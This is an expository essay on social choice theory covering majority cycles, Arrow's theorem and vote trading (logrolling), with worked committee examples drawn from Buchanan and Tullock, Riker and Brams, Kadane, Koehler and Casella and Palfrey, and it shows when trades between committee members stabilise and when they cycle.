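# Combining conflicting preferences and rewards, and when trades between the parties cycle

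## Why conflicting preferences are hard to combine

Preference aggregation is the task of making one decision for several parties who want different things. The parties may be voters, committee members, or people who disagree about which of an AI system's answers is better. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, discusses this last case alongside that of a family planning a holiday. Economists and political scientists study preference aggregation in social choice theory. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns the parties' preferences or rewards into one choice, ranking or policy (a plan for what to do in each situation). Majority voting is the most familiar example. Parties with several issues to settle can also bargain, each giving way on one issue in return for support on another.

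*Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), describes a township of a hundred farmers. They can reach the state highways that cross it only by local roads, and four or five farmers depend on each road. Anyone may propose repairing a road. The farmers decide each proposal by simple majority, and everyone shares the cost through the property tax. If each farmer votes on each road by his own interest, no road gets repaired, because the farmers who would only pay for it far outnumber those who use it.

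A hypothetical township has twenty roads with five farmers on each. Each repair costs every farmer 1 unit in taxes and brings 30 units to each farmer on the repaired road. If the farmers vote on each repair separately, every proposal fails by 95 votes to 5. Yet if the township repaired all twenty roads, each farmer would pay 20 units and gain 30, so all hundred prefer repairing every road to repairing none.

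An outcome is *Pareto-dominated* when another outcome is better for at least one party and worse for none, and "no repairs" is dominated. *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a later chapter by the same two economists, explains that the test is appealing because nobody has to measure one person's satisfaction against another's. But the test leaves most disputes open, since many outcomes can be undominated at once.

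The farmers can escape by making a deal. Suppose those on eleven roads, 55 people, agree to vote for one another's repairs. All 100 farmers pay 11 each, but only those 55 gain 30, and the other 45 get nothing. The loss to the 45 is an *external cost*, a loss that a trade imposes on parties who took no part in it. Buchanan and Tullock thought that majority rule almost always produces such costs, because a winning coalition needs only a bare majority and can ignore everybody else. They also thought the coalition was unstable, because the excluded farmers can win over a few of its members by promising them very good maintenance. The new majority is then just as unstable as the old one.

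### What a rule has to go on

In the township, five people with a great deal at stake lose to ninety-five with very little. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) gives a smaller example, in which two voters who care deeply can lose to three who hardly care. Some theorists regard this as a virtue of majority rule, but anyone who regards it as a defect has to say what the rule should take into account besides the number of votes.

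A rule needs at least an *ordinal* input, which is only each party's ranking of the options. A *cardinal* input adds intensities, or how much better one option is than another. Whether intensities help depends on whether the parties share a scale. The farmers in the road example do, because taxes and benefits come in the same unit, so one can add them up across farmers and compare totals.

Different people's preferences often have no shared scale. Economists usually infer how strongly a person prefers one option to another from her choices between gambles. Suppose Ann prefers A to B and B to C, and finds B exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C. Her preferences can be scored as 1 for A, ½ for B and 0 for C, but 100, 50 and 0 describe them equally well because both sets of scores predict the same choices between gambles. Either set can be used to compare the gap between A and B with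 Ann's own gap between B and C, but not to compare her gaps with Ben's. If Ben likes C best and his scores are added to Ann's, the option with the highest total may depend on which of Ann's two sets is used.

Even with a shared scale, voters might not report their preferences honestly. Jones points out that voters who know that intensity counts have a reason to claim that every issue is of the highest importance to them.

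### The smallest majority cycle

So it is tempting to stay with rankings, which ask less of everybody. Majority voting on rankings runs into trouble with only three voters and three options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option therefore beats one rival and loses to the other by two votes to one. This pattern is called a *majority cycle*. The example has no *Condorcet winner*, meaning an option that a majority prefers to each other option in a head-to-head vote.

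Every voter in the table has consistent preferences, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The inconsistency appears only when "the majority" is treated as a single person, although a different pair of voters forms the majority in each contest. Whatever the group chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative, so the order of voting determines the result. If a chairman puts two options to the vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, if the first vote is between A and B, A wins it and then loses to C, but if the first vote is between B and C, B wins it and then loses to A.

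If each of the three voters is replaced by a bloc with the same ranking, the cycle remains as long as every bloc has less than half the votes, even if the blocs differ in size. When the blocs are exactly equal, the problem extends beyond majority voting. The rankings are then perfectly symmetrical, so no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can pick a single winner without drawing lots.

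### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn rankings into a group ranking without such trouble. He laid down conditions that look modest one at a time. The group's result must always be an ordering of the options and never a cycle, a requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Social Ordering. The other four, under the names that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives them, are:

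- *Unrestricted Domain*: the rule works for any coherent rankings the voters may have.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- *Non-Dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking must always follow.
- *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*: the voters' preferences between X and Y alone fix how the group ranks X against Y. What they think of Z makes no difference.

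Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five.

To see where the conflict comes from, take three voters and a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike. Under Independence, the rule's ranking of two options can depend only on how many voters prefer each one. If the rule sides with the two voters whenever the split is two to one, the preferences in the table above produce a cycle, and if it sides with the one, they produce the same cycle in reverse.

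The remaining possibility, calling every such split a tie, leads to a contradiction. Suppose the voters rank the options X Y Z, Y X Z and X Z Y. They split two to one between X and Y, and again between Y and Z, so both pairs tie. In an ordering, X must then tie with Z. But all three voters prefer X to Z, so Weak Pareto requires X to rank above Z. Arrow's own result is much stronger because, in place of equal treatment, he assumed only that there is no dictator.

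Each way to avoid this result drops a condition. Pairwise majority voting drops Social Ordering. Another way is to drop Unrestricted Domain, for instance by assuming that the options lie on a line and that every voter prefers options nearer to their favourite. Majority cycles then disappear, and with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The three voters above do not fit on any such line, because whichever option is in the middle, one of them ranks it last.

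A rule that counts the intensity of preferences has to give up Independence. Suppose three voters prefer X to Y by 1 unit each, and two prefer Y to X by 3 units each, on a shared scale. A rule that adds up the units picks Y, by 6 to 3. If the two voters' preference for Y weakens to 1 unit each, the rule picks X, by 3 to 2. The group's ranking changes even though every voter still ranks X and Y the same way. One can equally say that such a rule fails Arrow's condition or that it falls outside his framework, which uses only rankings.

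If each voter's scale is private, this escape requires giving up Independence. When we consider only X and Y, we can stretch and shift any voter's scale until the better option scores 1 and the worse scores 0, which leaves only the order. To recover some information about intensity, the designer of the rule has to measure X and Y against other options, for example by scoring each voter's best among all the options at 1 and the worst at 0. The choice between X and Y can then depend on how much a voter dislikes Z, which Independence forbids. The Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each voter ranks it above, violates Independence in a similar way while using only rankings.

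### Trading votes across two issues

Committees have another way to let intensity in, and it requires no one to report a number. A member who cares little about one issue can give up her vote on it in return for someone else's vote on an issue she cares about. This is a *vote trade*, or logrolling. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, treat votes as if they were physical ballots, each labelled with its proposal, which members can hand over without any worry about broken promises. One of their examples has five members and two proposals. The numbers give what each member gains or loses if a proposal passes, and a proposal that fails is worth 0 to everyone:

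| Member | A passes | B passes | Both pass | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | +2 | +3 | 0 |

These members have *separable preferences*, meaning that what each wants on A does not depend on what happens to B, so one can add the two columns. This assumption excludes, for example, a council member who wants a library or a swimming pool but does not want to pay for both. *Aggregation* gives an example from AI training. If raters' preferences were separable across helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer could aggregate each criterion separately, but a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk of harm.

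Without trading, both proposals pass by three votes to two, and members 3 and 4 each end up at −1. Member 3 badly wants A to fail and only mildly wants B to pass. Member 4 has the same preferences with A and B swapped. So member 4 gives member 3 his ballot on A in exchange for member 3's ballot on B. Both proposals now fail by three votes to two, and both traders rise from −1 to 0. This is an *improving trade*, which leaves every participant strictly better off if the vote is held immediately.

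Members 1, 2 and 5 had no say in the swap. They lose 1, 1 and 3, and these losses are its external cost. Neither outcome Pareto-dominates the other, since each is better for somebody. If all five members share a scale, the traders gain 2 in total and the others lose 5, so the committee has a net loss of 3. The same swap would have benefited the committee overall if the other three had lost less than 2 in total. If the members have only private scales, these totals are meaningless, but the trade still goes through because members 3 and 4 need to consult only their own rankings of the outcomes.

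### The hope of 1962

Buchanan and Tullock defended vote trading when many political scientists still condemned it as a devious way to frustrate the majority. They argued that a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter could both gain if the opponent were free to offer something in exchange. Their example was a proposal to deny Southern Democrats access to free radio time. It might pass in a national referendum, where voters cannot easily trade. It would have no chance in Congress, because the threatened minority's friends would promise support on other bills to stop it. By their account, trading changes the result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, and strongly enough to give up votes on other issues.

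The second part of the hope was that vote trading would prevent cycles. Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* quotes Tullock's claim that where logrolling is the norm, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes". Tullock's evidence was indirect. Working parliaments do not seem to cycle, and their members have many opportunities to trade votes because they make many decisions. The sociologist James Coleman similarly suggested in 1966 that exchanging votes offers a way around Arrow's theorem.

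As Miller summarises Buchanan and Tullock, trading generally leads to a definite outcome that is socially more desirable than the outcome without it, though not the best possible. Whether trading reaches a definite outcome is a separate question from whether that outcome is an improvement, and either claim could be false while the other is true. Trading might end in an outcome that most members regret, or it might never end, even though every trade pleases the people who make it.

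## A committee whose trades leave every member worse off

In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, the political scientists Riker and Brams (1973) showed that a series of vote trades can leave every member of a committee worse off than if nobody had traded. They accepted the strongest point in favour of vote trading, which is that nobody trades without expecting to gain. But while a member gains from each trade she joins, she loses from each trade that others make without her, and the losses can add up to more than the gains.

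In 1935, E. E. Schattschneider described how the United States Congress wrote its tariff law. The plan was to protect a few deserving industries, but legislators ended up protecting so many that the policy no longer served its purpose. Riker and Brams wanted to explain when such failures happen.

### Three members and six motions

In a constructed example, Rosa, Sam and Tess vote on six motions, each of which splits them two to one. On each motion, the lone member values winning at 3, the two in the majority value winning at 2 each, and losing is worth 0.

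| Motion | Alone (winning is worth 3) | In the majority (winning is worth 2 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa | Sam, Tess |
| 2 | Sam | Rosa, Tess |
| 3 | Sam | Rosa, Tess |
| 4 | Tess | Rosa, Sam |
| 5 | Rosa | Sam, Tess |
| 6 | Tess | Rosa, Sam |

Without trades, the majority wins every motion. Each member is in the majority four times and alone twice, so each gets 4 × 2 = 8.

Rosa and Sam then trade votes on motions 1 and 2. Sam votes Rosa's way on motion 1, and she votes his way on motion 2. Each now wins a motion worth 3 and loses one worth 2, a gain of 1. Tess loses 4 because she had been on the winning side of both motions. Sam and Tess make the same kind of trade on motions 3 and 4, and Rosa and Tess on motions 5 and 6.

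| | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Who prefers this to the line above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 8 | 8 | 8 | |
| After Rosa and Sam trade | 9 | 9 | 4 | Rosa, Sam |
| After Sam and Tess trade | 5 | 10 | 5 | Sam, Tess |
| After Rosa and Tess trade | 6 | 6 | 6 | Rosa, Tess |
| Back to no trades | 8 | 8 | 8 | all three |

Each trade benefited the two members who made it, yet all three members have gone from 8 to 6. The first outcome therefore Pareto-dominates the final one, so we can say that the trades did more harm than good without using a shared scale. We needed such a scale to say this of the trade in the five-member committee discussed earlier.

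The table also contains a majority cycle. At least two of the three members prefer each line to the one above it, and the last line is the same as the first.

Tess cannot protect herself by refusing to trade. If Rosa and Sam trade and she stays out, she ends with 4. Each of her two trades adds 1 to her total whatever the others do, so she is better off making both. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, notes that Riker and Brams also found that a member does worst by holding out while the others trade. The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players end up worse off when each makes the choice that is individually best.

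### Why no pair can undo the damage

After the three trades, each member holds two of the three ballots on each of the two motions she cares about most. Rosa and Sam might look for a fourth trade to undo some of the damage. They cannot change the outcome of motions 4 and 6, because Tess holds two ballots on each. They disagree on the other four motions, and on each of these, whichever of them values winning at 3 is already winning.

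If Rosa gives up *a* of her wins and Sam gives up *b* of his, Rosa's total changes by 2*b* − 3*a* and Sam's by 2*a* − 3*b*. These changes add up to −(*a* + *b*), which is negative, so Rosa and Sam cannot both gain. The same holds for the other pairs, so the allocation is stable if only pairs may trade.

All three members can do better by returning every traded ballot. Each then loses two motions worth 3 each and wins four worth 2 each, a net gain of 2. But once each member is back at 8, every pair has the same reason to trade as before. To stay at 8, they need a binding agreement that covers all three, or a rule that no trade goes ahead without everyone's consent.

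The trades could also have ended differently. When the totals stand at 9, 9 and 4, Rosa and Sam can trade with each other again, on motions 5 and 3, which takes them to 10 each and leaves Tess with 0. No group can make an improving trade from there. Rosa and Sam cannot both gain, because they already win both motions on which they agree, and each of the others goes to whichever of them values it more. Tess cannot offer either of them a better trade, because Sam holds two ballots on each motion Rosa is losing, and the reverse is true for Sam.

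Sam gets 10 whether he makes his second trade with Rosa or with Tess. Rosa gets 10 if he trades with her and 5 if he trades with Tess. Requiring each trade to be an improvement does not determine which one he makes, so a committee whose members start with 8 each can end with all of them sharing a loss or with one member losing everything.

### Riker and Brams's own committee

*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reproduces an example that Riker and Brams used, with three members and six proposals. As in the earlier five-member committee, the numbers are what each member gains or loses if a proposal passes.

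| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | +2 | −4 |
| Y | +3 | −4 | +2 |
| W | +2 | −4 | +3 |
| Z | −4 | +2 | +3 |
| T | −4 | +3 | +2 |
| V | +2 | +3 | −4 |

Without trades, all six proposals pass by two votes to one, and each member gets 2. Members 2 and 3 then trade on X and Y, which changes the totals for members 1, 2 and 3 to −4, 4 and 4. Next, members 1 and 2 trade on W and Z, and the totals become −2, 6 and −2. Finally, members 1 and 3 trade on T and V, so all six proposals fail and each member gets 0.

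Each trade raises the two traders' totals by 2 each and lowers the third member's by 6. The order of trades matters here too. Casella and Macé point out that members 2 and 3 could have followed their first trade with a second one on W and V. The totals would then be −8, 5 and 5, and neither a pair nor all three members could improve on that by trading again.

Whether trading hurts everyone in the constructed committee depends on how much a member who is alone values winning. Suppose this value is *v* instead of 3. A trade gives each trader *v* − 2, so members trade whenever *v* is above 2. Each member takes part in two trades and loses 4 from the third, for a total change of 2(*v* − 2) − 4, or 2*v* − 8. All three therefore lose if *v* is between 2 and 4, and all three gain if it is above 4. If *v* is 5, everyone goes from 8 to 10. Trading thus serves passionate minorities, as Buchanan and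 Tullock hoped, when *v* is above 4. When *v* is between 2 and 4, the minority cares enough to trade, but not enough to make up for the harm the trades do to others.

Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society and that systematic trading causes the paradox. The constructed committee does not support that contrast. On a shared scale, a single trade changes the committee's total by 2(*v* − 2) − 4, the same expression as before. So one isolated trade lowers the total exactly when a full round of trades hurts everybody, except that the whole loss falls on one person. The same happens in Riker and Brams's own example, where the traders gain 4 from the first trade and the outsider loses 6. However rarely members trade, trading is beneficial only if the outsiders have less at stake than the traders.

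A chairman can also leave every member worse off without any trades. Casella and Macé report an example by Câmara and Eguia (2017) with three voters and three issues. Each issue is worth 3 to one voter and −2 to each of the other two, so every issue fails when the voters decide them separately. The chairman splits each issue in half and writes three bills, each combining half of one voter's issue with half of another's. Voters 1 and 2 each gain ½ from the first bill and voter 3 loses 2, so it passes by two votes to one. The other two bills pass in the same way, and every voter ends at −1. These gains and losses are half those in the example of Rosa, Sam and Tess.

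### Only one outcome can be a Condorcet winner

Tullock and Coleman had argued that vote trading would eliminate cycles in majority voting. In a 1967 reply to Coleman, R. E. Park found an obstacle to this that takes only a few lines to prove. Kadane derived it independently in *On Division of the Question* (1972) and stated it more exactly.

Suppose a committee with an odd number of members votes on a list of yes-or-no issues. The members have separable preferences, and none is indifferent on any issue. Let M be the outcome in which the majority gets its way on every issue, which is the result of voting on each issue separately without trades. Any other outcome, P, goes against the majority on at least one issue. Changing only that issue gives an outcome that every member of that majority prefers to P, because their preferences are separable. P therefore cannot be a Condorcet winner, so M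 is the only possible one.

M may also lose a majority vote to another outcome, in which case there is no Condorcet winner and a majority cycle must exist. Starting from the outcome that beats M and returning one issue at a time to the majority position produces such a cycle, because each change has majority support and the last one leads back to M. In the constructed committee, M gives each member 8, and Rosa and Sam both prefer the outcome that gives 9, 9 and 4. Restoring motion 1 to the majority position turns this into 6, 11 and 6, which Sam and Tess prefer. Restoring motion 2 then gives 8, 8 and 8, which Rosa and Tess prefer, so a single trade is enough to create a cycle of three outcomes.

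Majority preferences can cycle even when a full round of trades makes every member better off, as it does if winning alone is worth 5. The same three outcomes then give the members 8, 8 and 8, then 11, 11 and 4, then 6, 13 and 6. A majority still prefers the second outcome to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Knowing that majority preferences cycle is therefore not enough to predict whether the committee will regret its trades.

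Forbidding deals across issues can also leave every member worse off, so M is not always worth defending. Kadane gives an example with three voters and three measures, each of which taxes one voter a dollar and pays thirty cents to each of the other two. Every measure has majority support, so all three pass, and each voter pays a dollar and receives sixty cents. All three voters would prefer that every measure fail. If voters 1 and 2 trade votes to defeat the measures that tax them, they each gain thirty cents and voter 3 loses a dollar. Rejecting all the measures unanimously would take an agreement among all three voters, which would leave each of them forty cents better off than if all the measures passed.

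Kadane was mainly interested in division of the question, a parliamentary rule that lets a member ask for a separate vote on each part of a motion. If the chairman applies it automatically to every amendment, M is the only outcome that defeats every amendment. In the tax example, this keeps the committee at the result that everyone dislikes, and Kadane suggested that the committee might do best to adjourn.

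Kadane also looked at revised state constitutions that conventions put to voters between 1967 and 1969. Five states put the whole revision to a single vote, and all five rejected it. Four states split theirs into a total of 37 parts, and 35 passed. Kadane's explanation was that most voters liked reform but each change had a few fierce opponents, who could join forces only against a single package. The results fit this explanation, but nine states are not many, and those that split the question may have had less controversial revisions.

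### Koehler's equivalence

Bernholz (1973), in *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, proved for two yes-or-no issues that majority preferences run in a cycle if a majority prefers some package deal to M. Miller (1975), in *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox*, used the one-issue-at-a-time argument above to reach the same result for any number of issues. He thought it ironic that students of American politics stressed logrolling while dismissing majority cycles as a mathematical curiosity.

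Koehler went further and claimed that the conditions for a vote trade and the conditions for a majority cycle are logically equivalent. He took his conditions for a trade from Riker and Brams. Two members must be on opposite sides of two motions. Each must be winning on one and losing on the other, and must care more about the one he is losing. Each must also be pivotal, meaning that if he switched his vote on the motion he is winning, his side would lose it.

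For three members and two yes-or-no motions, Koehler was right. Two traders are a majority of three, so if both prefer the traded outcome to M, M is not a Condorcet winner. Conversely, if some outcome beats M, it must differ from M on both motions, since an outcome that differs on only one loses to M on that motion. Two members must then prefer to reverse both motions. Neither can be in the majority on both, and each motion has at most one member opposing the majority, so the two are losing on different motions and each cares more about the one he is losing than the one he is winning, which meets the conditions for a trade.

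With five members, both directions fail. Casella and Palfrey's five-member committee, in which members 3 and 4 swapped ballots and defeated both proposals, shows a trade without a cycle. Members 1, 2 and 5 all preferred passing both proposals, and each proposal had a majority on its own, so passing both was a Condorcet winner. The two traders changed the result only because the other three kept voting as before. Miller's 1977 overview uses a committee with the same structure to refute Koehler.

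He takes a case of a cycle without a trade between two members from Ferejohn (1974), in *Sour Notes on the Theory of Vote Trading*. The numbers below fit the rankings in Miller's version:

| Member | A passes | B passes | Both pass | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | +2 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | +2 | +3 | 0 |

Proposal A passes by four votes to one and B by three to two. Members 1, 2 and 3 would all prefer both to fail. A majority would rather pass A alone than nothing, and another majority would rather pass both than A alone, so the majority preferences form a cycle. But no two members can profit from it on their own, because A fails only if members 1 and 2 both give up their votes for it, and B fails only if member 3 gives up a vote for B.

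Koehler conceded the point in a rejoinder and proposed to restore the equivalence by allowing trades among any number of members. As Miller observes, this resolves the case of the cycle that no pair can exploit, but it doesn't address the trade in which two members leave a contented majority worse off.

### What survives of the claim

Part of the trouble was vocabulary. Ferejohn complained in 1974 that there was "remarkably little agreement on concepts or definitions" in this literature. Miller separated two kinds of deal that others had treated as one. In the first, a majority prefers the new outcome and has the votes to impose it whatever the rest do. In the second, a smaller group changes the result because the other members don't change their votes. Thomas Schwartz had already seen in 1975 that the key distinction is whether a majority benefits. This is easy to miss in a committee of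 three, where any two traders form a majority.

A correct version of the equivalence is that, with separable preferences and yes-or-no issues, some majority prefers a package deal to M if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. This follows almost immediately from the Park and Kadane result, because M is the only possible Condorcet winner, and it is one unless a majority prefers another outcome.

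Even here, having a majority cycle is not the same as having no Condorcet winner. Joe Oppenheimer had argued in 1972 that a deal among minorities is possible if and only if there is a cycle, but Miller found that a cycle is necessary and not sufficient. In one of Miller's examples, three members face three issues, and each is alone in the minority on the issue she cares about least. Nobody wants to trade, and M is the Condorcet winner. But there is a cycle among the three outcomes that each depart from M by giving one member her way on her least important issue. Majorities prefer the concession to member 2 over the concession to member 1, the concession to member 3 over the concession to member 2, and the concession to member 1 over the concession to member 3. All three outcomes lose to M, so the cycle does not make a deal possible.

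The other assumption is separability. Bernholz replied to Koehler in 1975 with an example of three members whose wishes on one bill depend on the fate of the other:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | neither passes | both pass | A alone | B alone |
| Member 2 | B alone | both pass | neither passes | A alone |
| Member 3 | A alone | both pass | neither passes | B alone |

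The members vote on A first, and each votes for the side that contains their favourite outcome, so members 1 and 2 defeat A. Members 1 and 3 then prefer to defeat B too, and neither bill passes. Members 2 and 3 would rather have passed both bills. There is no cycle, because passing both beats each of the other three outcomes by two votes to one. A majority wants a different outcome because the members voted without looking ahead.

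Bernholz concluded that the link between deals and cycles rests on separable preferences. Miller, who considered separability quite restrictive and often implausible, showed that the link can also rest on foresight. If every member anticipates how the vote on B will follow from the vote on A, the committee passes both bills, and no majority wants to change the result. Member 2 needs no partner, because if he votes for A, it passes, and he and member 1 then pass B.

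These results undermine Tullock's claim. Under these assumptions, trades that a majority would support are possible only where majority preferences already lack a Condorcet winner. Trading cannot produce one, because only M could be a Condorcet winner and the committee reaches M without trading. Park drew the stronger conclusion that M was the only possible stable outcome of trading, and Coleman replied that Park's assumptions were unrealistically restrictive. Koehler also thought that trading made outcomes unstable, though he did not suggest that real legislatures start cycling rapidly whenever members trade.

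Whether instability follows depends on whether members exchange promises or ballots. In the constructed committee, once each member has 6, Sam and Tess would both like to take motion 1 away from Rosa. If Sam had only promised Rosa his vote, he could break the promise, and the cycle could continue. Koehler's own example includes a trade meant to release a member from an earlier agreement. But if Sam has given Rosa his ballot, she holds two of the three votes on that motion, and Sam and Tess cannot take it from her. Casella and Macé conclude that majority cycles and endless trading have no logical connection when members can enforce trades and judge each one by its immediate result. Casella and Palfrey later proved that there is always a sequence of trades that leads to a stable allocation, even when majority preferences cycle.

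## When a sequence of vote trades ends and when it repeats

In the five-member committee described earlier, members 3 and 4 swapped ballots and defeated both proposals. Members 1 and 2 can now make their own swap. Member 1 values A at +2 and B at −1, while member 2 values A at −1 and B at +2. If member 1 gives member 2 her ballot on B in exchange for his ballot on A, both proposals pass again. Members 1 and 2 each rise from 0 to +1, and members 3 and 4 fall back to −1. Members 3 and 4 cannot respond, because each already holds two ballots on the proposal he most wants to defeat and none on the other, so they have nothing left to offer each other.

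This committee stops after two trades, and the outcome is the same as before trading. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, asked whether trading always stops. They began by specifying the trading process, because earlier writers had often left it vague.

### The trading process

Trading starts from some distribution of ballots, usually one ballot per member on each proposal. If no group can make an improving trade, trading stops. If a group can make one, it does, and the process repeats from the new distribution. When several improving trades are available, a selection rule determines which one is made. The rule may be random, or may favour large gains or particular members, and it may depend on earlier trades. Once trading stops, each member casts all her ballots for the side she prefers, and a simple majority decides each proposal.

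A trading group can be any size from two members to the whole committee, unless the committee forbids some groups. Members need not trade ballots one for one. A member may even give a ballot away without getting one in return if the deal as a whole leaves her better off.

The model makes four main assumptions:

- Every proposal either passes or fails.
- Preferences are separable.
- Trades are enforceable, and whoever receives a ballot may trade it again.
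- Traders do not look ahead. They compare the outcome before a trade with the outcome immediately after it, and ignore any trades that might follow.

The last assumption is strong, and it is why members 3 and 4 made a trade that members 1 and 2 could immediately undo. In a later laboratory study, though, Casella and Palfrey found that subjects' ballots moved towards stable allocations.

Stable allocations always exist. For example, an allocation is stable if one member holds most of the ballots on every proposal, because nobody can offer her anything and nobody can change an outcome without her. But this doesn't guarantee that a committee whose members start with one ballot each on every proposal can reach a stable allocation through improving trades. Each trade changes the outcome and may create new reasons to trade, so the process could in principle go on forever.

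### Why trading usually stops

Casella and Palfrey answer the question with a number they call a member's *score*. Her score is the number of ballots she holds on each proposal times how much she cares about that proposal, whether for or against, summed over all proposals.

In the five-member committee, member 3 gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1. With one ballot on each, his score is 3. After he swaps with member 4, he has two ballots on A and none on B, so his score rises to 4. When members 1 and 2 trade, his score stays at 4 because his ballots don't change, but his payoff falls from 0 to −1.

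In some trades between two members, every ballot traded changes the result of a proposal that had a margin of one vote. In such a trade, each member gives up one ballot on every proposal she stops winning and receives one on every proposal she starts winning. She gains only if she cares more about the proposals she starts winning than the ones she stops winning, so her score must rise, by exactly as much as her payoff. Nobody else's score changes. There are only finitely many ways to distribute the ballots, so scores cannot rise forever, and a sequence of such trades must end.

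In this simple case, a member's score includes her gains from her own trades but not the external costs of other people's trades, so every score can rise while everyone becomes worse off. Rosa, Sam and Tess each began with a score of 14 and a payoff of 8. After their three trades, each had a score of 16 and a payoff of 6.

If pairs of members swap single ballots in this way, trading ends quite soon, because each swap moves one of a member's ballots to a proposal she cares about more. A member who starts with one ballot on each of *K* proposals can trade at most *K*(*K* − 1)/2 times, which is once if there are two proposals.

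### Four voters who make a deal and undo it

The argument can fail when more than two members trade at once. Casella and Palfrey give an example with seven voters and four proposals:

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voters 5, 6 and 7 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

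Each proposal starts with a majority of four to three. Voters 1 to 4 each like one proposal and dislike the other three, so each ends up with 2 − 3 = −1. These four would all prefer every proposal to fail, and they can arrange this by trading votes. Voter 1 trades her vote on A for voter 2's vote on B, and voters 3 and 4 do the same with C and D.

Once all four proposals have failed, voters 1 and 2 do better by reversing their trade, which makes A and B pass again. Voters 3 and 4 then reverse their trade too.

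| | Proposals that pass | Voters 1 and 2 (each) | Voters 3 and 4 (each) | Voters 5, 6 and 7 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | −1 | −1 | +4 |
| After the deal among four | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 and 2 trade back | A, B | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| After 3 and 4 trade back | A, B, C, D | −1 | −1 | +4 |

Every trade made its participants strictly better off, yet everyone now has the same ballots as at the start. If the selection rule keeps choosing these three trades in this order, trading never ends.

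The two pairs are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by trading back whatever the other does.

The four-voter deal also lowers scores. Voter 1 gives up a ballot on A, where her stake is 2, for a ballot on B, where her stake is 1, so her score falls from 5 to 4. She would not make this swap with voter 2 alone, because it would lower her payoff from −1 to −2. She agrees because the swap between voters 3 and 4 defeats C and D, which is worth 2 to her. When she and voter 2 trade back, her score returns to 5.

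The four voters could have avoided the loop by giving all four of their ballots on A to voter 2, those on B to voter 3, those on C to voter 4 and those on D to voter 1. Each proposal would then have an opponent holding four of its seven ballots, so all four proposals would still fail. But voters 1 and 2 could no longer trade back. Voter 2 could let A pass for voter 1's sake, but he would want B in return, and voter 3 would control B. Voter 3 would want C from voter 4, who would want D from voter 1. A deal that gave all four voters what they wanted would pass all four proposals and leave each of these voters at −1. So this allocation is stable, and the committee can reach it in a single trade.

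### Pairs who swap needless ballots

Trading between pairs can also loop, if the pairs include ballots that make no difference to the outcome. Casella and Palfrey show this with five voters and four proposals:

| Voter | A passes | B passes | C passes | D passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

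Proposals A, B and D pass at first. Voter 1 then gives voter 2 a ballot on A and one on D, and receives ballots on B and C. Voter 2 makes the same exchange with voter 3, voter 3 with voter 4, and voter 4 with voter 1. Ballots on A and D therefore move around the four voters in one direction, while ballots on B and C move in the other.

| Traders | Proposals that pass afterwards | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
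|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A, B, D | +1 | 0 | +5 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | D | +2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | A, C, D | +4 | +2 | +2 | −4 | −3 |
| 3 and 4 | A, B, C | 0 | +2 | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 and 1 | A, B, D | +1 | 0 | +5 | −2 | −1 |

Each trader gains 1 from each trade, and after four trades all the ballots are back where they started.

In the first trade, only the ballots on A and B matter. Voters 1 and 2 both support C and D, so swapping ballots on those proposals doesn't affect the outcome. But voter 2 gives C a weight of 3 and D a weight of 1, so this needless swap lowers her score by 2. The swap on A and B raises it by 1, so her score falls from 7 to 6. It returns to 7 when she trades with voter 3. Voter 4's score falls and recovers in the same way in the last two trades.

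Suppose the same pairs trade in the same order but swap only the ballots that matter. They exchange A for B, then A for C, then D for B, then C for D. The outcomes are the same as before, and the committee again returns to passing A, B and D. But the ballots are not back where they started, and the scores of all four traders are 2 higher. The first trade cannot happen again because voter 1 no longer has a ballot on A to give.

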